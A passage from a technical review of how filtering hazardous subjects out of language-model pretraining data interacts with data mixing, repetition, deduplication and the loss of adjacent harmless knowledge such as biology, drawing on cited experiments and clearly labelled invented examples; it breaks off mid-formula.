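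Late upsampling remains common in recent models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes two stages of midtraining after 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, the first of which included data on science and "other niche knowledge". Developers who filter need to take particular care during midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues removed benchmark questions mainly from their midtraining data, because earlier work suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. If so, a document about the target that ends up in a late mixture, such as the annealing mixture that O'Brien and colleagues refilled, may do more harm than the same document would earlier in training.

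### Thresholds for learning facts

The mixing law describes a smooth change in average loss, but knowledge of particular facts can appear suddenly. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, showed this with biographies of invented people. Each biography gave five facts, such as birthplace and employer, in varied wording. The researchers mixed the biographies with educational web pages and tested whether the model could complete sentences about each person.

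A 70-million-parameter model, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies in the mix, learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the text. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy up to a share of 30%, then reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%. More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens, and its accuracy was still near zero.

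Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Suppose biographies have a share r of the training text, each fact has a frequency p within the biographies, and M is the model's capacity. Using one more unit of capacity to store facts reduces the total loss by r × p. The alternative is to use that unit for web text. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants, the alternative reduces the total loss by

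(1 − r) × A × α × M^(−α−1).

Facts are worth storing only when r × p exceeds this threshold. Every biography appears equally often, so the biographies all cross it at about the same mixture share.

A larger model gains less from devoting more capacity to web text, so it can use that capacity to learn rarer facts. The theory predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls roughly as 1/M^(α+1), where M is model size. In an experiment with biographies of varying frequency, Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15, against a prediction of 1.28. At the measured value, a model ten times larger would learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in three families of public models, where larger models answered questions about more obscure topics. That evidence is weaker because they used Wikipedia page views to approximate how often each fact appeared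 in training.

Real subjects contain both common and rare facts, which would cross their thresholds at different shares of the training mixture. The average across facts can then change smoothly, so the results are probably compatible with Ye and colleagues' law. Gu and colleagues also expect thresholds to be less visible in varied data, but they argue that the model may still fail to learn any particular fact that is too rare.

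One remedy was to remove some of the biographies. Because the share of biography text stayed fixed, each remaining biography appeared more often. The 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was near zero with the full set, but rose to 24% with a quarter of the biographies, 37% with half, and 40% with 56%. With 62.5%, it fell back to near zero.

Upsampling after filtering can also change what a model learns from adjacent text. If a filter removes two fifths of the biology documents and the developer repeats the rest until biology is back to its original share, the model reads each surviving fact more often. It may then learn some facts that were previously too rare. But any target facts the filter missed also become more frequent, and the model might learn some of those too.

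The form of the text also affects how much a model learns. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues trained models on real Wikipedia biographies and added very short summaries of the key facts, keeping the biographies and summaries together at 10% of the training data. When the summaries had 30% as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned about 20 times as many facts as it did without them. A developer choosing substitute text should therefore consider how often it states each fact, as well as how many tokens it has on the subject.

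### Applying these methods after filtering

The mixing methods optimize the average score, or the score on tests that the developer chooses. None of them was designed to keep the model's knowledge of a subject low, so using them without changes could restore some of the knowledge that the filter removed. The mixture for Olmo 3 favored science because science text improved the test scores, and some of the best text for a biology exam is also the closest to medicine. In one set of experiments, Chen, Murray and colleagues included a medical exam and a test of laboratory protocols among the scores they optimized. If a developer who had filtered out medicine optimized for the same scores, the method would favor substitute text that teaches medicine.

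The formulas can still be useful, since a developer can fit one for the target as well as for the subjects to keep. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that medicine and biology each make up 10% of a corpus, and that the filter removes all the medicine and nothing else. In both formulas, c = 2, k = 1.5, and the coefficient for other text is zero. In the formula for the loss on medicine, the coefficient is −4 for medical text and −1.5 for biology text. In the formula for the loss on biology, it is −3 for biology text and −1.5 for medical text.

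| Mixture | Loss on medicine | Loss on biology |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2.87 | 2.96 |
| Medicine replaced by other text | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Medicine replaced by biology text | 3.11 | 2.82 |

Adding biology text more than makes up for the harm to performance on biology, but it also cancels about 40% of the rise in the loss on medicine. A developer could set a minimum for the loss on medicine, then find the mixture that meets it with the lowest loss on biology. Olmo 3's procedure already fits a separate formula for each test, so including medical text as a test would mean running one more test on the same small models. Some of those models would have to be trained on mixtures with no medical text, or the formula would be extrapolating to the case that matters most.

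Using small models to choose a mixture would be riskier here than in ordinary mixing, where a wrong ranking of two mixtures usually makes the large model somewhat weaker. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that a small model may learn nothing from rare target facts that a larger one picks up. A substitute could then look safe in every small run while the full-size model still learns some of the removed subject from it, so the developer would need to repeat the test on models close to the final size.

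## What repetition and deduplication do to the substitute

In the 1,000-unit example, filling 80 units with the 35 adjacent units that survived the filter takes 2.3 passes. Whether that refill preserves the model's knowledge of the adjacent subject depends on how much a model learns from repeated text.

### The value of another pass

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, to measure this. They assumed that each pass over the same text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before it. The total is then a geometric series, which they approximate as

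effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one). Effective data is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text. The constant R* sets how fast repeated text loses value, and a fit to 182 of the runs gave 15.387756. With that value, a second pass is worth 97% as much as the first, a fifth pass 80%, and a sixteenth 39%. However often the text repeats, it is never worth more than 16.4 times its length in fresh text.

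For the 35 adjacent units, the formula gives:

| Passes | Units read | Worth in fresh units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 1.7 (restores the old share) | 60 | 59.4 |
| 2.3 (fills the whole gap) | 80 | 78.2 |
| 4 | 140 | 130 |
| 16 | 560 | 370 |
| No limit | No limit | 574 |

The 45 repeated units that fill the gap help training about as much as 43 fresh ones would. The largest experiment supports the claim that repeating data a few times does little harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model was trained for four epochs, or passes, on 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than when it was trained once on 178 billion tokens. Many developers have since treated four epochs as a ceiling, although Muennighoff and colleagues found useful gains up to about 16.

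The formula can't predict that repetition does harm, because effective data never falls as R rises. Some of the models did get worse with more passes, and the researchers excluded the runs where they identified this from the fit. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, saw the same pattern in models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. The loss fell and then rose as the models overfitted, memorising details of the training text that don't help with new text. A much higher weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters toward zero, delayed this. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With the best weight decay, the best number of epochs was 8 or 16, depending on model size.

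How many times a text can usefully be repeated depends on the training recipe as well as the text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens. When each training step used 512 sequences of text, the best result came after 8 passes over the data, with a loss of 3.124. With 64 sequences per step, the best result came after 20 passes, with a loss of 2.977. Repacking the documents into new sequences on every pass, along with changing how the model stores its vocabulary, raised the best number of passes to 32 and lowered the loss to 2.946. But small steps make training slow, so a developer with a deadline may not be able to use the best recipe.

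### Repeating one subject among fresh text

The formula describes a model that repeats its entire dataset. After knowledge filtering, a developer would more likely repeat only the adjacent text while the rest stays fresh. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of mixture in more than 2,000 training runs, combining a small set of German, mathematical or other specialised text with effectively unlimited general text. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. They attribute this tolerance to the steady supply of new general text, which holds back overfitting. Overfitting began at a predictable number of repeats, whether the repeats came from a small dataset or from giving the scarce text a large share of the mixture.

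In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that repetition stopped helping after fewer passes. Their setup is closer to a refill because they fixed the number of training tokens, so every repeated token displaced a fresh one from the web. They repeated code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text between one and seven times. Loss on new mathematical text was lowest at about five passes, and the other three subjects did best with fewer. Subjects that the model predicts well tolerated more repetition, with a correlation of −0.94 between the lowest loss and the best number of passes. The amount of unique text made almost no difference. Li and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off: more passes teach the model facts it has not yet learned but also fit it to incidental details of the particular documents.

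The two papers also report opposite effects of model size, but both results can be true because they allocated training tokens differently. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models did best with fewer repeats at a given number of training tokens. Li and colleagues gave each model training tokens in proportion to its size, as developers usually do, and found that larger models did best with slightly more repeats. The second comparison is more useful to developers, and it suggests that a number of passes that is safe for a small model will also be safe for a larger one trained on proportionally more tokens.

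A small test of a substitute can still mislead if it repeats the text less often than the full run will. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) corrects for this by shrinking the source in proportion to the run. If a run has T tokens and a share h of them comes from a source with n unique tokens, the source repeats T × h / n times, which stays the same when T and n are cut by the same factor. A developer testing a run at a hundredth of full length should therefore use only a hundredth of the adjacent text.

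Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2022, as Muennighoff and colleagues describe it, that repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times significantly lowered a model's performance. The repeated data would have made up about a tenth of training. The example's 2.3 passes are far fewer, but if a harsher filter left only 5 of the 60 adjacent units, restoring the old share would take 12 passes, more than Li and colleagues would recommend for any of their four subjects.

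These studies also measured loss on new text of the same kind as the repeated text, so the formula's 78 units are equivalent to 78 units of whatever adjacent text survived the filter. They may add very little to the model's knowledge of the harmless subjects closest to the target.

### Better text again or worse text once

A developer who has run out of good adjacent text can repeat it or accept fresh text of lower quality. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared these options for general web text. It used RefinedWeb, a lightly filtered web collection, and DCLM-Baseline, which keeps the tenth of it that a quality classifier scores highest. Ten passes over the smaller collection gave better results than one pass over the larger, as long as the researchers raised the weight decay. At the usual setting, a model with 12.6 billion parameters averaged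 0.489 on 22 tests after ten passes. Doubling the weight decay raised this to 0.523. A single pass over the same amount of equally good text scored 0.550, so repetition still lowered the score.

Sedova and colleagues got the opposite result with a much smaller set of good text. They repeated the best 1% of a web collection, only 26 million tokens, and compared it with wider selections that included slightly worse documents. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 with the narrow selection and 2.33 with roughly the best tenth. The number of repetitions probably explains the conflict. Even if the narrow selection made up only a tenth of the training mixture, it would have to repeat more than 100 times in a run of that length, compared with ten times in Fang and colleagues' experiment.

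### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took this comparison to its limit and asked whether a model with enough compute needs quality filters at all. Their source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Since they could not train on all 240 trillion tokens of their version, they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They applied five standard filters to the smallest sample:

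| Filter | Share of tokens it keeps |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Limited repetition within the document | 45.3% |
| English text | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (the three filters above and similar ones) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

Across their experiments, they trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They tuned the weight decay and varied the length of training widely to get the best result from each dataset. The score was the average loss on three other collections, made up of ordinary web pages, educational pages and synthetic texts.

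With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. The model with 15 million parameters did better on four of the five filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, and the gap did not appear to be narrowing. But from 330 million parameters upward, the unfiltered sample overtook all five filtered versions after enough training, and did so earlier in larger models. The unfiltered sample's lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, which could have made the comparison unfair, but the unfiltered sample still did better when the researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens from that filter.

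As the sample grows, a model needs much more training to overtake RefinedWeb. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion, so the total training tokens rose from under 1 billion to about 100 billion. A model with 80 million parameters overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but would never do so on the largest.

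From these points, Mohri and colleagues forecast how much compute it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens to beat training on RefinedWeb. They made one forecast with training tokens per parameter fixed at 600 and another with epochs fixed at four. Both gave about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest pretraining runs. The agreement is some reassurance, but both forecasts extrapolate the same measurements from 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger.

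They also added deliberately useless text to the smallest sample. One kind was random strings built from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. Small models did worse with these strings, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The other kind was extra web documents with their words in random order. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with this text than without it, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text, and even then the loss was still falling. If a shuffled sentence contains both "France" and "Paris", the model can still learn that the two are connected. The shuffled text did make the model worse at predicting the first word of a document, before anything indicates whether the words will be in order.

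Mohri and colleagues judged a filter by whether the model predicted general text better, but a knowledge filter is supposed to make the model worse at one subject, so these results don't show that removing a subject is a mistake. They do give a reason to filter that subject carefully. If a large model can learn from shuffled words, it can probably learn something about the target from badly written or badly extracted pages that a quality filter would have removed. Mohri and colleagues also looked for Common Crawl documents relevant to exam questions in several subjects. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. A developer who drops the quality filters therefore adds more usable text on every subject, including the target.

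These quality filters also removed far more text, between 50% and 98% of the tokens, so the filtered models had to train on a small remainder many times while the unfiltered models still had new text. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list removed 8.4% of documents. Removing that much has little effect on general loss, and a developer with spare text can replace it with new documents.

The study is relevant to false positives, the harmless documents that a broad filter removes by mistake. If even poor text is useful to a large model, losing these documents matters, especially for a developer with plenty of compute and little data. Text that failed a quality filter could also serve as substitute data if it passed the knowledge filter, although a classifier trained on clean documents may miss target text in messy ones.

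### Copies and deduplication

The number of passes is hard to know if the corpus already contains copies. The simplest form of deduplication compares web addresses or whole documents and keeps one of each. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes two finer methods. One sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which puts repeated passages next to each other, so a single scan can find those above a set length. The other, MinHash, finds documents that differ in only a few words. It turns each document's short word sequences into numbers, keeps only the smallest as a signature, and compares signatures to estimate how much two documents overlap. The paper treats two documents as copies if their signatures match and a closer comparison gives a similarity above 0.8.

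MinHash remains common, and *LSHBloom* (2024) lists Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used it. But many developers split the largest corpora into parts and remove copies only within each part, partly because comparing everything takes a lot of computation.

Deduplication can remove far more text than a knowledge filter. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus of 3 trillion tokens, reports that removing repeated web addresses cut 53.2% of documents and removing identical documents cut 14.9% of the remainder, which leaves about 39.8% of the original documents. A developer with a fixed budget must then replace the removed text with new documents or further passes over the unique ones.

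The benefit for the model is less certain than it sounds. Muennighoff and colleagues removed overlapping documents from a fairly clean web collection, which left 21 billion tokens that they had to repeat four times, and found no improvement on 19 language tasks. Fang and colleagues explain why deduplication can even hurt. They selected 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline in several ways and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each selection:

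| Selection | Average of 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove all copies, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random from the full collection | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Take one copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Leaving many copies in the training data gave the worst results, with an MMLU score no better than guessing. But removing all duplicates before sampling gave worse results than sampling directly. A small random sample contains few duplicates anyway, and it is more likely to include documents that appear many times in the collection, which tend to be better, as the last row also suggests. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the number of copies of each document deliberately, with more copies of documents that score highly on a quality measure.

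That advice amounts to setting mixture weights for single documents, and ordinary deduplication changes the weights of whole subjects without anyone choosing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 1,000 documents, counting copies, are about biology. Each biology document appears twice and every other document appears four times. Deduplication leaves 30 biology documents and 235 others, raising biology's share of the corpus from 6% to 11%. If the biology documents had been the more widely copied ones, biology's share would have fallen. A developer who wants to restore an adjacent subject to its old share therefore has to decide whether to measure that share before or after deduplication.

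Hidden copies also make a refill more repetitive than it looks. The rate depends on the size of the collection. Fang and colleagues found that 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline consisted of near-copies, and that this rose to 83% in a version built from 20 times as much of the crawl. Applying those rates to the 35 adjacent units gives a rough idea of the effect on an 80-unit refill:

| Copies among the 35 units | Unique units | True passes to fill 80 units | Worth in fresh units |
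|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 2.3 | 78 |
| 33% | 23.5 | 3.4 | 76 |
| 83% | 6 | 13.4 | 57 |

The last column assumes that every document repeats equally often. In practice, a few documents would have most of the copies, and the model would get even less from them.

Deduplication may also reduce the number of target documents that the filter missed. Copies of a document contain nearly the same words, so a filter that misses one will usually miss the others. Twenty missed documents might be four copies each of five documents, and deduplication would leave only five. Since Gu and colleagues found that models may not learn facts that appear too rarely, the model might fail to learn the facts in those documents. This is an inference, because the deduplication experiments above measured general performance and not knowledge of a filtered subject.

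The effect could be weak or even go the other way. Deduplication doesn't remove documents that state the same fact in different words, and documents the filter missed that had no copies take up a larger share of the smaller corpus. If only 398 of 1,000 documents remain and the developer fills the old budget by repeating them, the model trains on each missed document 2.5 times instead of once. It would be safer to use the same tools to group copies before filtering, then remove the entire group whenever the filter flags any member. This would catch documents that the filter missed because of a small difference in wording.

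### Repeated and fresh substitutes

For the corpus as a whole, whether repetition is good enough depends largely on how much text was removed. The table applies Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to a corpus of 1,000 units, assuming the developer fills the gap by repeating all the text that survived. If the developer used fresh text of the same kind instead, the last column would be 1,000 in every row.

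| Removed | Similar case | Passes over the rest | Worth in fresh units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4% | O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list | 1.09 | 999.7 |
| 20% | Glarou and Jaggi's document filter | 1.25 | 998 |
| 61% | Shilov and colleagues' Spanish stories | 2.6 | 970 |
| 97.9% | DCLM-Baseline's share of Common Crawl | 48 | 329 |

For most knowledge filters, then, fresh text would barely improve general performance. The last row is probably too optimistic, since 48 passes would make many models overfit.

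Fresh text doesn't have to resemble the text it replaces. Muennighoff and colleagues filled part of a budget of 84 billion tokens with Python code. Performance on language tasks didn't fall until code made up more than half of the data, and two tasks improved as soon as they added any code. Repeating the language text began to lower scores after about four passes. These were broad language tests, so they don't show that code could replace biology text for questions about biology.

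The choice matters more for the adjacent subject, which can lose a large share of its text even when the filter removes little of the whole corpus. In the example, the filter removed 4.5% of the corpus but 42% of the adjacent text. Repeating the surviving documents makes their facts more frequent, while fresh documents can add facts the surviving ones lack. If the developer can find enough documents that pass the filter, fresh adjacent text should preserve more of the subject than repetition, even though the formula treats two passes over the same text as almost as valuable as new text.

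Repeated and fresh text can expose the model to the same amount of target text. Suppose that the filter in the example misses 2% of the target text, or 0.4 of the 20 units, and that this text ends up among the adjacent survivors. A model that goes through the survivors 2.3 times reads 0.9 units of target text, all from the same few documents. Filling the gap with fresh adjacent text takes about 2,290 units of raw text, in which the filter would also miss 0.9 units of target text, but the model would read each of those documents once. Repetition therefore shows the model fewer target facts, each more often. Because models have to see a fact often enough to learn it, repetition could be the riskier of the two, unless the fresh documents happen to state the same facts.

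## What happens to adjacent harmless knowledge

A filter can damage knowledge of an adjacent subject by mistakenly removing harmless text about it, or by removing target text that also taught the model about it. Five studies measured adjacent knowledge in filtered models before any fine-tuning, but only O'Brien and colleagues deliberately replaced some of the removed text with text on adjacent subjects. The others mainly show how much damage substitute data would need to repair.

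### Damage without false positives

The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues comes closest to isolating the loss caused by removing the target text itself. Wikipedia's own classification service scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic. Their narrow filter removed only the biology articles, and their broad filter also removed articles on the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained models with 254 million parameters and averaged the results over three training runs.

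Moving training steps to other text lowered the loss on general subjects with both filters. But the loss on adjacent subjects rose even with the narrow filter, which removed no articles labelled as medicine, chemistry or earth science. The refill had given those subjects about 4% more training, so the model must have learned more about them from the biology articles than from the extra text. The broad filter raised the loss more because it also removed articles on the adjacent subjects.

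Unfamiliar vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation. A model trained on text where biological terms are rare will give them a low probability everywhere, which raises its loss on any text that contains them. Shilov and colleagues reduced this problem by calibrating each model before the test, which adjusts how likely it is to predict each token.

The case is less clean than it sounds because each article has only one label. An article on how a drug affects cells might be labeled biology even though half of it is medicine, so the narrow filter also removed some medicine. But any filter that works on whole documents has this problem, so the result is still a fair guide to what a developer should expect.

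### The cost of a broad filter

Glarou and Jaggi used a document filter that removed 20% of tokens, but they counted only the most medical 5% as medical when they tested their models. Much of the lost biology was probably in the other 15%. They measured what the models still knew by calculating the loss on the text of correct answers to exam questions. This can detect changes in models that are too small to pick the right option reliably.

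The table shows how much that loss rose compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Biology rise as a share of medicine rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 | 35% |
| 224 million | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 | 24% |
| 521 million | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 | 29% |
| 1.03 billion | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 35% |

Biology suffered a quarter to a third as much as medicine, with no clear trend as the models grew. There are few biology questions, but a rise this large in all four models is unlikely to be due to chance. The general subjects hardly changed.

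The proportional refill lowered the loss on general web text, so a developer who looked only there would have missed the damage. It also gave the models more training on the surviving biology, but they still did worse on biology questions. Glarou and Jaggi did not test a refill made of biology, so their results show how large the damage was but not whether a better substitute would prevent it.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

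If much of the damage comes from losing useful sentences that appear in the same documents as medical ones, a filter that removes only the medical tokens should do less harm. Rathi and Radford tested this by varying the strictness of a document filter and a token filter, and training a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset. For any given loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology.

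They then trained models with 1.8 billion parameters, trained them further on multiple-choice datasets, and gave them exam questions. Models trained with either kind of filter did little better than guessing on two medical exams. Token filtering removed more medical knowledge than document filtering on two of the three medical tests, and models trained with either method did equally well on harmless subjects. The token-filtered models were slightly worse than the unfiltered model at biology, but no worse at other sciences or non-science subjects.

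The two methods differed far more when Rathi and Radford measured loss. They calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest models, it would need about 1/30 of the filtered model's compute to match document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 to match the version of token filtering that hides medical words.

The biology results probably look better because Rathi and Radford removed medical documents from their biology test set, and then removed individual medical tokens from what was left. This makes sense if the aim is to measure biology alone. But biologists often write about diseases and drugs, and a model that predicts those words poorly is less useful to them even if it predicts the rest of a biology paper well.

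Glarou and Jaggi also trained models with token filtering, but their results are less encouraging. The loss rose by 0.61 to 1.01 on biology answers and by 2.39 to 3.04 on medical answers, both about twice as much as with their document filter. The rise for biology was therefore 25% to 33% of the rise for medicine, almost the same ratio as with the document filter.

The two papers can both be right. Rathi and Radford compared the methods at equal medical loss, while Glarou and Jaggi's token filter removed far more medical knowledge than their document filter. A document filter strong enough to remove as much might have damaged biology even more. The document-filtered models also benefited from a refill, which the token-filtered models did not get. Still, a developer who switches to token filtering and removes more of the target could end up with a model that knows less biology than before.

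### Exam scores in larger models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which were large enough to answer some exam questions correctly. They included more science than usual in the annealing mixture so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio. They filtered that mixture with either the keyword list alone or both the keyword list and the classifier. When they used both, they replaced the rejected documents with approved ones.

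They combined each of these with two pretraining filters. The table shows scores on all of MMLU, the general exam. The scores before annealing come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where the research group EleutherAI describes the released models.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | MMLU before annealing | MMLU after annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.8% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 43.5% | 43.2% |
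| Keywords | Keywords and classifier, with approved documents added | 43.5% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier, with approved documents added | 41.0% | 43.9% |

The model trained with keyword filtering throughout scored 1.7 points below the unfiltered one. Using the classifier in annealing and adding approved documents shrank the gap to 0.1 points. The same change raised the score by three quarters of a point for the models in the last two rows.

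No other study comes this close to testing a substitute, but the comparison changes two things at once. The second annealing mixture kept the approved documents that the first one lost, which were 4.4% of the total, and added roughly as many again. Either change could have produced the gain. To separate them, O'Brien and colleagues would have needed to train another model, removing only the rejected documents and filling the gap with the ordinary mixture. Approved documents would then have made up about 4.6% of its annealing data instead of 9.4%.

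The gains are also small compared with the unexplained variation between models. Before annealing, the model with the gentler pretraining filter scored 2.4 points lower than the one with the harsher filter, the opposite of what we would expect if the scores reflected knowledge lost to filtering. A model trained with a far lighter filter, which removed only 0.9% of pretraining documents and 2.0% of annealing documents, had a final score of 44.1%, below the best filtered model in the table. In a separate experiment on test practice, O'Brien and colleagues list the unfiltered model at 45.7% and the model with approved documents at 44.7%, so the true gap may be closer to one point than to zero.

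Models with the same pretraining filter presumably started annealing from the same checkpoint, which removes some of this noise. The score rose in both cases, which is weak evidence that the combination of the milder filter and its substitute helped.

The whole-exam score is also a poor measure of biology knowledge. Only 454 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions are high-school or college biology, so a ten-point fall in biology would lower the total by just 0.3 points. Biology alone cannot explain the 1.7-point fall under keyword filtering, which amounts to about 240 questions, probably more than the unfiltered model got right in biology. Scores in other subjects must have fallen too, perhaps including the medical ones. O'Brien and colleagues chart biology separately and describe the filters' effects on general abilities as minor, but with so few biology questions, a small loss could go undetected.

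The average over all four general tests is no more reliable. It rose from 56.1% for the unfiltered model to 57.9% for the one with approved documents, but this is weak evidence that filtering made the model better. Almost all of the increase came from LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's score on that test had fallen by 16 points during annealing, so differences there probably have little to do with biology.

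### Science scores at different thresholds

Chen and colleagues measured adjacent knowledge with MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, and target knowledge with questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported how much of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing remained after filtering:

share kept = (filtered score − 25%) / (unfiltered score − 25%).

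At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered the model's score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the model kept 67% of its advantage over random guessing. Chemistry and biology questions were among the harmless tests that showed no significant drop. Across the other thresholds and filters tested, overly aggressive filtering hurt chemistry and biology most, but the preferred filter did not seem to harm either subject.

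The same formula allows a rough comparison with O'Brien and colleagues' models. With keyword filtering throughout, the model kept 58% of its advantage on the more robust version of WMDP-Bio and 91% on MMLU. With the classifier and approved documents in annealing, it kept 50% and 99.5%. Both filters therefore removed more target knowledge than Chen and colleagues' did, although the tests and models differ.

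Chen and colleagues' model scored less than nine points above chance on the weapons-related questions, and damage is harder to detect in a model that weak. If it was about as weak in chemistry and biology, losing a tenth of its knowledge there would have lowered its score by less than one point. Their result rules out severe damage to the model's scientific knowledge, but not a modest loss.

### The dispute over precision

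Researchers disagree about whether better filters can avoid this damage. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters removed a lot of useful text, but regard this as an engineering problem that better classifiers can solve. In their blog post about the study, they say they were surprised that removing about a tenth of the training data did so little harm, and conclude that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. Shilov and colleagues see an inevitable trade-off, because labels are expensive, dangerous passages appear inside harmless documents, and many concepts have both harmful and beneficial uses.

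Chen and colleagues' experience shows that the engineering is at least difficult. Their most accurate classifier, a large model prompted with a definition of harmful content, reached an F1 score of 0.96 on their test documents. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it as a second step after a smaller classifier. The combined filter slightly raised the score on weapons-related questions instead of lowering it. They suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones they had used to test the classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues had more success with a second step, after training their classifier partly on labelled web documents that the keyword list had flagged.

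Better classifiers would not help with text that is both useful and dangerous. WMDP-Bio contains plenty of useful biology. One of its questions is about which viral vectors can carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which someone developing a gene therapy would need to know. Researchers count a filtered model's wrong answer to this question as a success, even though a biologist would consider it a loss. Part of the measured drop in target knowledge is therefore also a drop in adjacent knowledge.

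The disagreement is hard to settle because the usual tests cover high-school and college biology, such as cells, inheritance and evolution, which thousands of harmless web pages explain. The damage should be greatest in specialised subjects closer to the target. The keyword list includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells), so two such terms would be enough to remove an article on how vaccines work. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of both their biology and non-biology scores because these subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio, so neither score covers harmless virology.

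Multiple-choice questions may also be too easy to show the damage. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, studied unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. They took 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages, made models unlearn each one, and measured the effect on other passages. For one model and method, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages:

| Passages | Perplexity after unlearning, as a multiple of the original | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
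|---|---|---|---|
| The ones to unlearn | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Others on the same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The model became much worse at predicting related text, but its accuracy on related questions fell by only 3.6 points. Su and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that MMLU can miss this kind of damage. The method in the table is particularly blunt and works differently from filtering, so the numbers don't apply to filtering. But the results are a good reason to doubt that a stable exam score means adjacent knowledge is intact. Glarou and Jaggi's measure, the loss on the correct answer, is more sensitive, and it showed clear damage to biology knowledge.

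A stronger test would give filtered and unfiltered models biologists' work, such as planning an experiment with a harmless virus or finding the error in a laboratory protocol. The models in these studies are probably too small to do such work. Until someone runs this test on a larger model, the evidence supports only the claim that a filter can remove much of a model's hazardous biology knowledge while leaving most of its textbook biology knowledge in place.

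### What more adjacent text could repair

Extra adjacent text should help most when the filter has removed ordinary adjacent documents by mistake. Glarou and Jaggi's 20% cut is the clearest example. Much of the text it removed was harmless, similar text exists elsewhere, and the replacement text was mostly about other subjects.

It could also repair some of the damage in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, where the lost biology articles had helped with medicine and chemistry. The data mixing law that Ye and colleagues proposed gives a rough estimate of how much text this takes. If general text does nothing for the adjacent subject, then

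adjacent text needed = A + g × T,

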